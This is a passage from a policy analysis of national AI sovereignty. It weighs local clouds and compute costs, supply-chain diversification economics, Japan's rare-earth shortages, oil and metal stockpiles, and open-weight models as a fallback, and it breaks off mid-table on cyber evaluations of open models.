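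Other clouds have a local operator. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software in France, and Bleu, a venture between Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. An American order to Google would not apply directly to the staff of S3NS, who could probably keep the machines running but would stop getting new features and, more seriously, security fixes. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate infrastructure and staff resident in the European Union, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so its legal protection is weaker.

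The third type is a disconnected cloud, which runs on the customer's premises without any link to the provider's network. It offers the best protection against a sudden stop in service but costs more to run. Its main customers are defence ministries and intelligence agencies. Meinhardt and colleagues question how disconnected some of these systems really are.

OpenAI for Countries had 18 national initiatives by June 2026, about half of them linked to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Partners can get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language, and in some cases local hosting, but they can't inspect or modify the underlying model. A ministry with its own Nvidia cluster and an open-weight model has more control, although moving to another company's chips would mean rewriting much of its software.

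### Why running a model is within reach and training the best is not

Whoever controls inference determines whether a service keeps running and who can see the questions people ask it. Whoever controls training determines what the model learns, which languages it handles well and whether it will have a successor. Fine-tuning gives a government some control over what a model learns, for example by improving its Swahili or its knowledge of local law, but the result still depends on the model the original developer trained.

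Training costs far more. A common estimate of the computation needed is

C ≈ 6NT

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and T is the number of tokens in the training text. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion at a time, and its training text came to about ten trillion tokens. That gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. SK Telecom needed about 73 days for this on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s, or between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the chips would cost $5 million to $8 million.

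A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden administration's export framework, is 50 times larger. The Korean cluster would need ten years to finish it, and at the same efficiency the chips would cost $270 million to $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about five times as many operations as that threshold. A large company would use its chips more efficiently, but it would also pay for failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of released models. A country that paid for this once would have to pay again within a year or so to stay near the frontier.

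National projects are therefore smaller in scale. A table of national models in Lawfare lists $7.4 million for Taiwan's TAIDE models, which are fine-tuned versions of Llama, and about 256 Nvidia H100s for a recent model in the Emirates' Falcon series. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models in the CNAS index have fewer than 70 billion parameters. By comparison, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

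Running a large model needs much less hardware than training one. At one byte per parameter, A.X K1 takes up 519 gigabytes, so it fits on a single server with eight H200s, which has about 1,120 gigabytes of fast memory. Kimi K3 would need three such servers. A ministry could start with a few servers and add more as demand grew.

A national cluster of 1,024 accelerators would cost about $50 million to build, if each accelerator costs $30,000 and chips and servers make up 60% of the total. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, calculate that such a cluster would draw between 1.6 and 2.4 megawatts, including cooling. If each of its 128 servers produced 5,000 tokens a second and an average reply took 500, the cluster could produce about 110 million replies a day, plenty for the civil service of a medium-sized country. It could handle far fewer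 tasks for AI agents, which can work for hours and use millions of tokens on a single task.

### What a weaker model can do

Switzerland's Apertus shows what a country gets from training its own model below the frontier. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer in Lugano and published its weights, training recipe and data sources.

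Apertus performs well below the best models. But the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it now does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Officials can't paste confidential files into a foreign service, so the relevant comparison is with other models they can run locally. Fine-tuning a local model should also suit other narrow, repetitive jobs, such as sorting letters or searching case files. It is much less promising for finding intrusions in a power grid, where an attacker may have a frontier model.

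The comparison is a modest test, though, because Llama Scout dates from April 2025 and was never among the strongest models, and fine-tuning usually helps on the task it targets. Ticino's documents stayed private because the model ran locally, so the canton could have fine-tuned a French or Chinese open-weight model on the same computers with the same privacy. The main benefit Apertus adds is that Swiss officials can check what data went into it, which matters for copyright and for hidden flaws. Switzerland also keeps a team that can train the next version.

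### Does the dependence only move?

Critics say such programmes move dependence from one layer of the AI stack to another. CNAS, for example, argues that national data centres reduce reliance on American clouds but increase reliance on American chips. At least three-fifths of the projects in its index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The true share may be higher, because some projects don't disclose their hardware.

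The critics are right that dependence shifts to chip suppliers, but losing a chip supplier does harm much more slowly than losing a remote service, because installed chips keep working. If a tenth of a cluster's working accelerators failed each year and none could be replaced, 73% would still be running after three years. The owner would have time to look for another supplier or wait for a political settlement. Meanwhile, the cluster would fall behind newer hardware, which would hurt a research laboratory more than a tax office.

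A national data centre protects against a sudden cut-off only if its operator keeps the machines on. If Washington ordered Oracle to stop serving Abu Dhabi, the government cloud might go down even though the accelerators are in the emirate. SK Telecom and the University of Bristol would not have to obey a comparable order, though they too rely on Nvidia for software updates. The operator's nationality therefore matters more for this protection than the chip's. The programmes in the CNAS index often treat the two as a single question of using "American technology", which makes the Emirati and Korean projects look more alike than they are.

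A local machine also needs a model that its owner can keep, such as an open-weight one. A data centre that serves only OpenAI's models would have no models to run if the company withdrew them.

### Paying for idle machines

A national cluster costs nearly the same whether people use it or not. Spread over five years, the $50 million cluster costs about $10 million a year, and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $2 million. With N accelerators in use for a fraction u of the 8,760 hours in a year, the cost of each useful hour is

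annual cost / (8,760 × N × u)

At full use this comes to about $1.40 an hour before staff and repairs, and at 25% use it is about $5.50. If a foreign cloud charges $3, the national cluster costs more when it is busy less than about 46% of the time. A government may reasonably pay that difference as insurance, but it should know the amount. Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused, after local governments and investors had rushed to build.

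Foreign partners can also leave. OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain and has pulled back from sites elsewhere. In *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues quote Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, warning that Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies. Khazna replied that it had seen no fall in demand.

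War makes such losses more likely. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that, after Iran's armed forces named the Emirati campus as a target, its planners began to replace the single ten-square-mile site with smaller, dispersed ones, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Just Security estimates that a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment would probably push returns in the Emirates below those in the United States.

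National data centres also need a lot of electricity. At full capacity, the Emirati campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Smaller clusters use much less power, but their carbon emissions depend on the local grid. Syed and colleagues estimate that a 1,024-GPU cluster would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh and 412 tonnes in Sweden. In the Emirates, the same cluster could use 34 million litres of water a year with evaporative cooling, about as much as 940 people need. Immersing the chips in a cooling liquid could cut water use to under 2% of that amount. Bangladesh could avoid most of the emissions by renting machines in Sweden, but it would then depend on a foreign operator to keep them running.

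## Is it safer to produce at home or to buy from several countries?

Buying from several countries is usually safer than relying on home production alone, if the suppliers do not share a factory, a refinery or a government that can stop them all. A domestic source helps most when it has its own factory and works alongside foreign ones. Economic models support this for accidents but largely leave out deliberate cut-offs. In 2010 and again since late 2025, Japan has faced such cut-offs of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment.

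### How a firm chooses its suppliers

In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) model an economy in which many firms each make a different consumer product from one critical input. A firm can buy the input at home or from abroad, where it is cheaper but the supply is riskier. The firm pays a fixed cost k to find each supplier, negotiate a contract and design the part, so a firm that uses both pays 2k.

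Supply can fail in two ways. A single supplier may have a strike or a faulty prototype, which affects only its own customer. Or an epidemic, a political conflict or a transport breakdown may close a whole country, which stops every supplier there. Each firm then buys from the cheapest supplier it has left and sets its price, or sells nothing if it has no supplier left.

Suppose a firm already buys abroad and is considering a home supplier as a backup. The backup earns money in two situations. In the first, the foreign country has closed and the home country is open. In the second, both countries are open but the firm's own foreign supplier has failed. Let h and f be the chances that the home and foreign countries stay open, and r the chance that a given supplier avoids trouble of its own. The firm should add the backup if

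h(1 − f)r × π₁ + hf × r(1 − r) × π₂ > k

where π₁ and π₂ are its profits in the two situations. π₁ is usually larger, because rivals that bought only abroad have nothing to sell.

In the baseline simulations, each country stays open 90% of the time and each supplier works 70% of the time, so a firm with one supplier can produce 63% of the time and a firm with suppliers in two countries can produce 86% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of that improvement comes from cases where one supplier has failed but both countries are open. A backup is therefore worth having even for a firm that expects no wars or embargoes.

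### When should the government pay for the backup?

Firms already have a reason to protect themselves against disruptions, which cost a typical firm 42% of one year's pre-tax earnings every decade, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by Grossman and colleagues. A government should step in only if firms buy less or more protection than is best for society.

The number of backups a firm chooses to keep can differ from what is best for the public for three reasons. The firm may keep too few because its price captures only part of what customers gain when a product stays available. It may keep too many because some of what it earns during a disruption comes at the expense of rivals that are also still selling, which benefits the firm more than society. Finally, firms charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too little of them even in normal times. Backups reduce this problem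 slightly by keeping more products on sale.

Which effect wins depends on how customers respond to prices. The simplest assumption is that a 1% price rise always cuts a product's sales by the same percentage, however expensive the product already is. In that case the first two effects cancel exactly and the overpricing remains. The best policy is a subsidy for firms that keep two suppliers, with no preference for home or foreign ones, whatever the differences in cost and risk. (If the government could also subsidise purchases to offset the overpricing, one constant subsidy would be enough and it should leave supply chains alone, but governments rarely pay such subsidies.)

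For many goods, customers become more sensitive to price as the price rises. A firm with a backup supplier then gains more at its rivals' expense than its customers gain, so firms keep too many backups. Ideal purchase subsidies would have to vary with each product and each disruption. Even with those subsidies, in one version of the model the government should tax a second supplier at its full cost, k. Without them, overpricing is a reason to subsidize backups instead. In simulations without purchase subsidies, the best policy is a tax on diversification when demand for the whole group of products responds weakly to price (an elasticity of 1.2) and a subsidy when it responds more strongly (1.7). Both are about a tenth as large as the tax in the case with ideal purchase subsidies.

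In the simulations, the best policy also supports whichever source too few firms use, even if that source is riskier. As foreign supply becomes riskier, more firms choose to buy only at home. If the home country then has a disaster, few firms have a foreign supplier to fall back on, so products disappear and prices jump. In one simulation, when the foreign country is about 20% less likely than home to stay open, the best policy is to tax firms that buy only at home and subsidise firms that buy only abroad. If foreign suppliers are instead cheaper and equally safe, too many firms buy abroad and the best policy shifts towards supporting home supply.

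The case for a subsidy is probably stronger for AI in essential services than for the consumer goods in the model. If a power company loses its intrusion detection system, the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the system's supplier, and the company has little reason to consider that harm when it chooses suppliers.

### Suppliers that cut off on purpose

Grossman and colleagues model political conflict, like an epidemic, as an event with a fixed probability. But the probability of a deliberate cut-off depends partly on the buyer. A government gains little leverage by cutting off a customer that can switch suppliers, so a second supplier may prevent some cut-offs as well as soften them. Their model omits this preventive benefit. However, a hostile supplier, unlike an earthquake, can wait until the customer's stocks are low and withhold the one product that has no alternative.

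Older work, which Grossman and colleagues review, dealt with embargoes. In 1976, Jagdish Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan modelled the chance of a disruption as depending on the volume of trade, and found a role for tariffs because individual traders ignore their own effect on the risk. Wolfgang Mayer showed in 1977 that subsidies for domestic production are the right response to a threatened interruption when an economy adjusts slowly. These results favour home production more than the 2023 model does. But they assume that a domestic product is a perfect substitute for the missing import, which is not true of a Chinese accelerator and an Nvidia one, or of an Apertus model and a frontier one.

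The 2023 model also omits stocks, longer supply chains and any limit on how much a surviving supplier can sell. It has only one foreign country, so it can't compare two foreign sources with one at home and one abroad. It assumes that the two countries fail independently. This assumption matters a great deal for accelerators, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC, though Grossman and colleagues say it only simplifies their formulas.

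### When every supplier uses the same factory

Suppose each supplier fails independently with a probability of 10% a year, and all of them rely on one factory that fails with a probability of 5%. A buyer with n suppliers loses everything if the factory fails, or if the factory works and all n suppliers fail:

P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10ⁿ

| Suppliers | Chance of losing all supply, one shared factory | Chance of losing all supply, a separate factory for each | Chance of losing at least some supply, one shared factory |
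|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 2.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% | 30.7% |

Adding a second supplier cuts the risk of a total loss by more than half. A third cuts it by less than one further percentage point, and adding more cannot bring it below the 5% risk from the factory they share. A domestic company that designs its own chips but has them made in that factory also faces at least a 5% risk.

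A home supplier with its own factory does much better, even if the factory is unreliable. If that supplier failed one year in five, a country that relied on it alone would be worse off than with a single foreign supplier. But adding it to two foreign suppliers that share a factory would reduce the chance of a total loss from 5.95% to about 1.2%, while adding a third foreign supplier that used the shared factory would only reduce it to 5.1%. A supplier with a separate factory in another foreign country would help just as much against accidents, but a domestic factory would also protect against action by foreign governments.

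A government with power over several suppliers creates a shared risk, just as a shared factory does. If Washington had a 5% chance each year of stopping sales by all three American chip designers, on top of the 5% risk at the factory, the minimum risk of losing all three would rise to almost 10% a year. To get below that, a buyer would need a supplier that doesn't use the factory and that Washington can't block.

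The table's last column matters if the surviving suppliers can't increase their output. With two suppliers that each provide half, a country loses some of its supply in 23% of years, compared with 14.5% with only one. The average share of supply lost is 14.5% a year in every row, so diversification without spare capacity turns rare total losses into more frequent partial ones. A hospital would welcome that, since it could reserve the remaining compute for urgent work, but a laboratory in the middle of a training run might not. TSMC's advanced lines are already full, so a buyer can't assume that one chip designer could quickly replace another's missing deliveries.

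### What happened when economists simulated reshoring

The main simulation is in *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions*, part of a 2025 supply-chain review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It compares today's trading system with a "localised" one in which every country puts a 25% tariff on all imported goods, gives its farms and factories subsidies worth 1% of GDP, and makes it half as easy for companies to switch between domestic and foreign suppliers or among foreign ones.

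In the localised system, world trade falls by more than 18% and world GDP by more than 5%, according to Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*. Every country loses between 1.1% and 12.2% of its GDP. India and China lose least, while Canada and the United Kingdom each lose more than 10%.

The OECD then simulated random rises and falls in the cost of trade between pairs of countries in both systems. GDP, production and consumption were about equally stable in the two systems, and in more than half of the economies GDP was less stable in the localised one. The test favoured localisation because every shock affected international trade, and localised economies trade less. But it also put localisation at a disadvantage by assuming that localised companies would find it harder to switch suppliers. That assumption is fair for rules that force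 firms to buy local products, but less fair for a government that pays for one chip factory and leaves imports alone.

We can learn little from the simulation about the worst risks in AI. Its shocks changed the cost of trade but never stopped it, and they were unrelated across countries, so none resembled the loss of Taiwan's factories. The model also has only 23 sectors, and the OECD warns that such broad groups can hide the problems of particular products, such as semiconductors.

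A related OECD exercise suggests that a limited reduction in trade costs much less. It modelled a 10% cut in trade between OECD members and six large emerging economies, including China. GDP fell by between almost nothing and about 1.7%, depending on the country and the method. The OECD also found that most sectors are more exposed to shocks in their own national economies than to shocks from abroad. Moving production home would not prevent domestic shocks and would expose more activity to them.

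Schwellnus, Haramboure and Samek (2023), in *Policies to strengthen the resilience of global value chains*, used the disruptions that Covid-19 caused in supplier countries to estimate the effect on output elsewhere. They found particularly large losses where an industry's supplies came from few countries. In simulations based on these estimates, buying from more suppliers substantially protected domestic production against a shock in any one country, and moving part of production home added only a little more protection. Technology that removes the need for an import, such as renewable energy in place of fossil fuels, could help about as much as diversification.

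These results come from the pandemic, when governments mostly wanted trade to resume. Countries closed at different times, so a buyer with many suppliers could usually find one that was open. Diversification works nearly as well as it can in those conditions, and nearly as badly as it can when a government that dominates an industry cuts off supply.

### Japan's first rare-earth shock

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. The light ones, such as neodymium, are fairly plentiful. The heavy ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, are scarcer and help magnets keep their strength when hot. Yttrium, which is grouped with the heavy ones, is used in coatings that protect jet engines and the inside of some chipmaking machines.

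In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China calls the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain, and traders soon reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. Beijing never announced an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how far shipments fell. But Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China at the time, and it took the episode as a warning.

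That autumn the Japanese government set aside about ¥100 billion for new rare earth mines, recycling, stockpiles and ways to use less. The most important investment went to Lynas, an Australian company with a mine at Mount Weld in Western Australia and an unfinished refinery in Malaysia. In 2011 the state resources agency JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz provided $250 million. In return, Lynas promised Japan about 8,500 tonnes a year, close to 30% of the country's demand.

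The refinery began producing in 2013, after prices had collapsed from their 2011 peak. Lynas lost money for years, and the Japanese lenders lowered its interest rate and postponed repayment. A private lender might have taken its losses and left Japan dependent on China again. The other remedies were also slow. Japan, the United States and the European Union won a case against China's export quotas at the World Trade Organization, but the final ruling came in August 2014, almost four years after the cut-off. In 2016, Honda began selling a hybrid car with magnets free of heavy rare earths.

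By the early 2020s China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen to about 60%. Japan achieved this without a refinery of its own, for a fraction of what it is now spending on Rapidus. It has a possible domestic source in mud on the sea floor near the island of Minamitorishima, but the mud is about 6,000 metres down and nobody mines it commercially.

The new supplier brought its own risks. In 2023 Malaysia nearly barred Lynas from importing ore for its refinery, because processing the ore leaves slightly radioactive waste.

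### The second shock hit what Japan had not replaced

Despite the fall to 60%, Japan still depended on China for nearly all its dysprosium and terbium, which are heavy rare earths, because Mount Weld's ore contains mostly light ones. In 2023 JOGMEC and Sojitz invested another A$200 million in Lynas in return for up to 65% of the dysprosium and terbium it would extract from that ore. Lynas did not produce dysprosium in Malaysia until May 2025, and then only in small quantities.

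Many countries that think they have diversified still depend on the same refiners. China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets but handles more than 90% of the later stages, such as refining, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). A buyer with mines in three countries may still need a Chinese refinery to process all its ore.

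In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven medium and heavy rare earths, including yttrium, to any country. Japan faced further restrictions after November, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japanese forces might become involved in a war over Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China restricted exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japanese military users, and on 24 February it barred such exports to 20 named Japanese organisations and put 20 more under closer review (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning*). The January announcement did not list the goods (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*), so importers had to guess what it covered.

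The Straits Times reported that by June China had exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan all year, and its yttrium shipments were about 1% of their 2025 volume. Shipments of light rare earths, which are not under Chinese export controls, had continued without major disruption. Japanese customs figures, which cover imports from all countries, show dysprosium down 82% to 13 tonnes in the first half of the year and yttrium down 74% to 204 tonnes, according to *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which cited Nikkei. Both sets of figures show declines too large to be only a delay in paperwork.

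Lynas may have protected Japan's light rare earths by making a Chinese cut-off pointless, but Beijing had another reason to spare them. It describes the controls as a way to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026), and the minerals it has withheld are mainly ones the defence industry uses, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Either way, Japan's average dependence was a poor measure of its risk, since Beijing could choose which metals to withhold.

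Yttrium is now the most urgent shortage. Japan's stocks would last only a few months, according to *FT* (Наумова, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The metal sells for about $9 a kilogram inside China and $1,150 to $1,175 outside. Judging by the customs figures, Japan imported roughly 800 tonnes in the first half of 2025, a rate of 1,600 tonnes a year. A year's supply would cost about $14 million at the Chinese price and more than $1.8 billion at the outside price. Before the controls, Japan could have bought a year's reserve, as governments do with oil, for less than many government buildings cost.

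The shortage also affects AI because it threatens the supply of yttrium coatings, which chip factories need. Japan's planned factory would depend on them, as TSMC does. Building a chip factory at home moves the last step of production to safer territory but leaves this dependence in place.

Tungsten, which Japanese companies use for cutting tools, shows how domestic production from different raw materials can offset lost imports. China has not exported some intermediate forms of tungsten to Japan since January. Large processors such as Sumitomo Electric and Mitsubishi Materials have compensated by using more scrap. Mitsubishi Materials already gets about 70% of its tungsten from recycled material and aims for 100% by 2030. Smaller companies may be less well placed. Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, found in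 corporate filings that the mineral shortages were beginning to affect the wider economy.

Japan has joined a Group of Seven pledge to rely on no single country for more than 60% of its rare earths by 2030. It had already reached roughly that level for all 17 metals combined before it began to run out of yttrium. The target would protect Japan only if it applied to each metal separately, and to refining as well as mining. A similar limit for AI accelerators would have to cover the factories that make them as well as the companies that sell them.

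## Can stockpiles and fallback systems cover a cut-off?

Stockpiles can cover a short cut-off if the goods keep their value in storage and the government has decided in advance who may use them. Oil and metals meet those conditions better than accelerators do. Installed chips keep working for years without new deliveries, though they fall behind newer ones. A country can't stockpile a model that runs on a foreign company's servers, but it can store an open-weight model and the machines to run it. Such a backup would have been enough for most offices during the June 2026 shutdown if they had practised switching to it.

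### Ninety days of oil

Japan had only a few months' supply of yttrium when China stopped selling it, but it holds more than 200 days of oil. The difference goes back to October 1973, when Arab producers cut their exports and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel in the Yom Kippur War. *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means* (Kilian, Plante and Richter, 2026) puts the loss at a little more than 6% of the world's oil supply. The price roughly quadrupled. Oil companies rerouted other producers' oil to the two embargoed countries, which spread the shortage across all importers.

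In 1974 the oil importers founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which now has 32 members. Each must hold oil stocks, public or private, equal to 90 days of its previous year's net imports, and be able to contribute to a joint release. The United States is now a net exporter, so the minimum no longer binds it, but its share of any joint release is still just over 40%, according to GAO's *Energy Security* (2026).

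IEA members released oil stocks together five times before 2026. The United States contributed 17.3 million barrels during the 1991 Gulf War, 11 million after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, 30.6 million during the fighting in Libya in 2011, and 180 million in 2022, when the IEA acted twice after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The sixth release is by far the largest. War with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz at the end of February 2026 and cut off close to 20% of the world's oil. On 11 March the members agreed to release 400 million barrels. According to IEA (2026), their pledges came to 426 million, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. About 28 million of the pledged barrels were extra production from Canada and Mexico.

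The reserves held plenty of oil but delivered it slowly. Governments had about 1.2 billion barrels and private companies another 600 million, according to Fast Company Middle East's *How strategic oil reserves work and why they matter now* (2026). In theory, that could replace a loss of 10 million barrels a day for six months. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expected the release to add about 3.3 million barrels a day, a third of such a loss. By 15 October the members had delivered about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), or roughly 1.6 million a day.

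Some of the stock was also the wrong product. The American reserve holds only crude oil, while by October the worst shortage was of diesel, partly because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. The Group of Seven agreed to release 100 million barrels over four months, with much of the diesel in the first 20 days (Occhino, *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*, 2026). In November the IEA announced that members would release another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027 (Lenta.ru, *Мировые запасы нефти решили откупорить*, 2026).

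The American reserve had meanwhile fallen to about 284 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982. Its equipment is also ageing. At the end of 2025 it could release oil at only about 61% of the intended rate, according to GAO findings reported by Quartz (2026). Congress has never updated the original 500-million-barrel goal, and it has ordered sales simply to raise money.

Studies find that releasing oil from reserves lowers prices, but not by much. Kilian and Zhou (2020), in *Does drawing down the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve help stabilize oil prices?*, estimated that the releases after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 cut the price by $2 a barrel after seven months. US Treasury economists estimated that the 2022 releases cut petrol prices by 13 to 42 cents a gallon, according to the accounting firm RSM. Many other analysts expected a cut of about 15 cents (Visualizing Energy's *Can releases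 from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve lower energy prices?*). Petrol still reached a record $5.01 a gallon in June 2022.

The oil price rose on the day the IEA announced the 2026 release. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners, quoted in Axios' *Trump faces limited gas-price options on Iran* (2026), thought traders had taken the announcement as official confirmation that the crisis was serious. But even partial cover is worth having. In Kilian and colleagues' model, a 20% loss of oil supply cuts annualised world growth in that quarter by 2.9 percentage points, and a 10% loss cuts it by 1.6.

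### Metals, and stocks that companies must keep

Metals are easier to store than oil because they need no pumps or caverns. The United States has stockpiled them for its defence industry since 1939. By law the stockpile is for national defence, not economic or budgetary purposes, so a president cannot open it just to lower prices. It was worth nearly $42 billion in today's money at its peak in 1952, but Congress had most of it sold after the Cold War, and by 2021 it was worth $888 million. In 2025 Congress voted $2 billion to rebuild it. In February 2026 President Trump announced a separate reserve for civilian manufacturers, Project Vault, with a $10 billion loan from the government's Export-Import Bank.

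Switzerland makes private companies hold its emergency stocks. A firm that imports or first sells a listed good, such as rice, heating oil or antibiotics, must keep a set quantity in the country. For petrol, diesel and heating oil, the stocks cover about four and a half months of consumption. The company owns the goods and regularly sells and replaces the oldest, so little spoils. Levies on the listed goods pay for storage and slightly raise consumer prices. The federal government opens the stocks only when the market cannot meet demand, as it did with fuel in 2018, when low water on the Rhine held up barges.

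The Swiss system avoids two of the American problems. Companies turn over the stocks constantly, so they do not decay unnoticed, and the government cannot sell them to balance its budget because it does not own them. Both systems still work only if the disruption ends before the stock runs out. A low river rises again within months, but China's restrictions on heavy rare earths have already lasted longer than a 90-day stock would.

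### Why a chip is different from a barrel

Burning oil destroys it. A country that imports all its oil and holds 90 days' worth has a full supply for 90 days and then none, unless it rations. Running a chip does not use it up. Suppose that accelerators last five years and that a country's fleet is evenly aged, so a fifth of the chips reach the end of their lives each year. After two years without imports, the country would still have 60% of its computing capacity. With a life of L years, the share left after t years is

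1 − t/L

Now suppose that a rival can still buy chips and doubles its fleet every year. The country's size relative to the rival, compared with where it began, is

(1 − t/L) / 2ᵗ

After two years that comes to 0.6 divided by 4, or 15%.

| Years since the cut-off | Own fleet still working | Position relative to the rival | Remotely hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 15% | 0% |
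| 3 | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 0% |

How a system compares with others matters to a research laboratory or a cyber-defence team, but hardly to a tax office. A cut-off ends access to a remotely hosted model at once, because the customer never held a copy.

The five-year life of accelerators is partly a choice. Owners often retire working ones because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. At the 10% annual failure rate assumed earlier for a national cluster, an owner who retired nothing would still have 81% of the fleet working after two years. The cheapest reserve may therefore be old machines that a data centre would otherwise scrap, provided it has the space and power to run them.

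New accelerators make a poor reserve because a country would need many of them and, unlike oil, they become outdated in storage. In the five-year example, the country would need spares equal to 40% of its fleet to keep capacity level for two years. If chips at a given price improve by 30% a year, a chip stored for three years does less than half the work of a new one at that price.

### What Chinese companies stored, and how long it lasted

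Huawei built up the best-known stockpile, spending about 167 billion yuan ($23 billion) on chips, components and materials in 2019, 73% more than the year before. In May 2020 the US government announced that it would cut Huawei off from TSMC, but it allowed 120 days for orders already in production, and TSMC delivered phone processors until the September deadline. The research firm Counterpoint found that Huawei had used up these processors by the third quarter of 2022. They lasted two years partly because Huawei was selling far fewer phones. A replacement processor made by SMIC reached customers in August 2023, so the stockpile covered about two of the three years Huawei needed.

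Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the American ban on it, and accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated the resulting stock at about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. It expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025, but Huawei is probably still using some of it in 2026.

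Nvidia's chips have lasted longer because their owners could keep using them. In November 2023, a month after Washington banned the H800, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough of them for at least two more generations of its model. In May 2025 he again said it had enough chips for several generations. Lau had reason to reassure investors, but DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024 and trained on 2,048 H800s, is further evidence that companies can do a lot with old stock.

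Chipmaking machines last longest of all, and can run for well over a decade with maintenance and spare parts. China spent about $25 billion on them in the first half of 2024, more than South Korea, Taiwan and the United States combined, and accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales by value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* attributes China's growing access to the technology for older kinds of chips partly to stockpiling.

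Few other countries could stockpile as China did. The Chinese buyers had billions of dollars to spend and months of warning, because Washington signalled most of its controls in advance or left gaps that took a year to close. Anthropic's customers had no warning of the June order.

### Should governments hold reserves of accelerators?

In February 2025 South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, announced that the government would secure 10,000 GPUs within the year. His aim was to keep up with AI development abroad, so the chips were meant for use rather than storage, although Fortune (2025) compared the plan to national reserves of fuel and food. Using the chips makes more sense than storing them because they lose value in storage.

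In *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group*, Newkirk (2025) proposes a Strategic Microelectronics Reserve for the United States. Newkirk points out that semiconductors make up thousands of different industries, from accelerators to the simplest components, so no reserve could hold every kind of chip. A shared open design would let one stock serve many buyers. That would probably work better for the cheap chips that carmakers lacked during the Nexperia dispute than for accelerators, whose designs change every year or two.

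A government could apply the Swiss principle to computing by keeping its reserve in daily use. Researchers and start-ups would run their work on a public cluster, on condition that hospitals and ministries could take it over in an emergency. This would avoid much of the cost of idle machines, but the government would have to decide beforehand who can declare an emergency and tell users whose jobs would stop first. Otherwise, universities and companies would each ask a minister for an exemption.

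### Open-weight models as insurance

A saved model is the closest thing AI has to a stockpiled barrel of oil, and copying it costs almost nothing. Its value as a fallback depends on how far it trails the closed models it would replace. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two leading open-weight models of 2026 performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested only hacking, and it warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps made in April by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

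In July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The other was a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through, in 32 steps. CAISI (2026) gives these results:

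| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American closed models |
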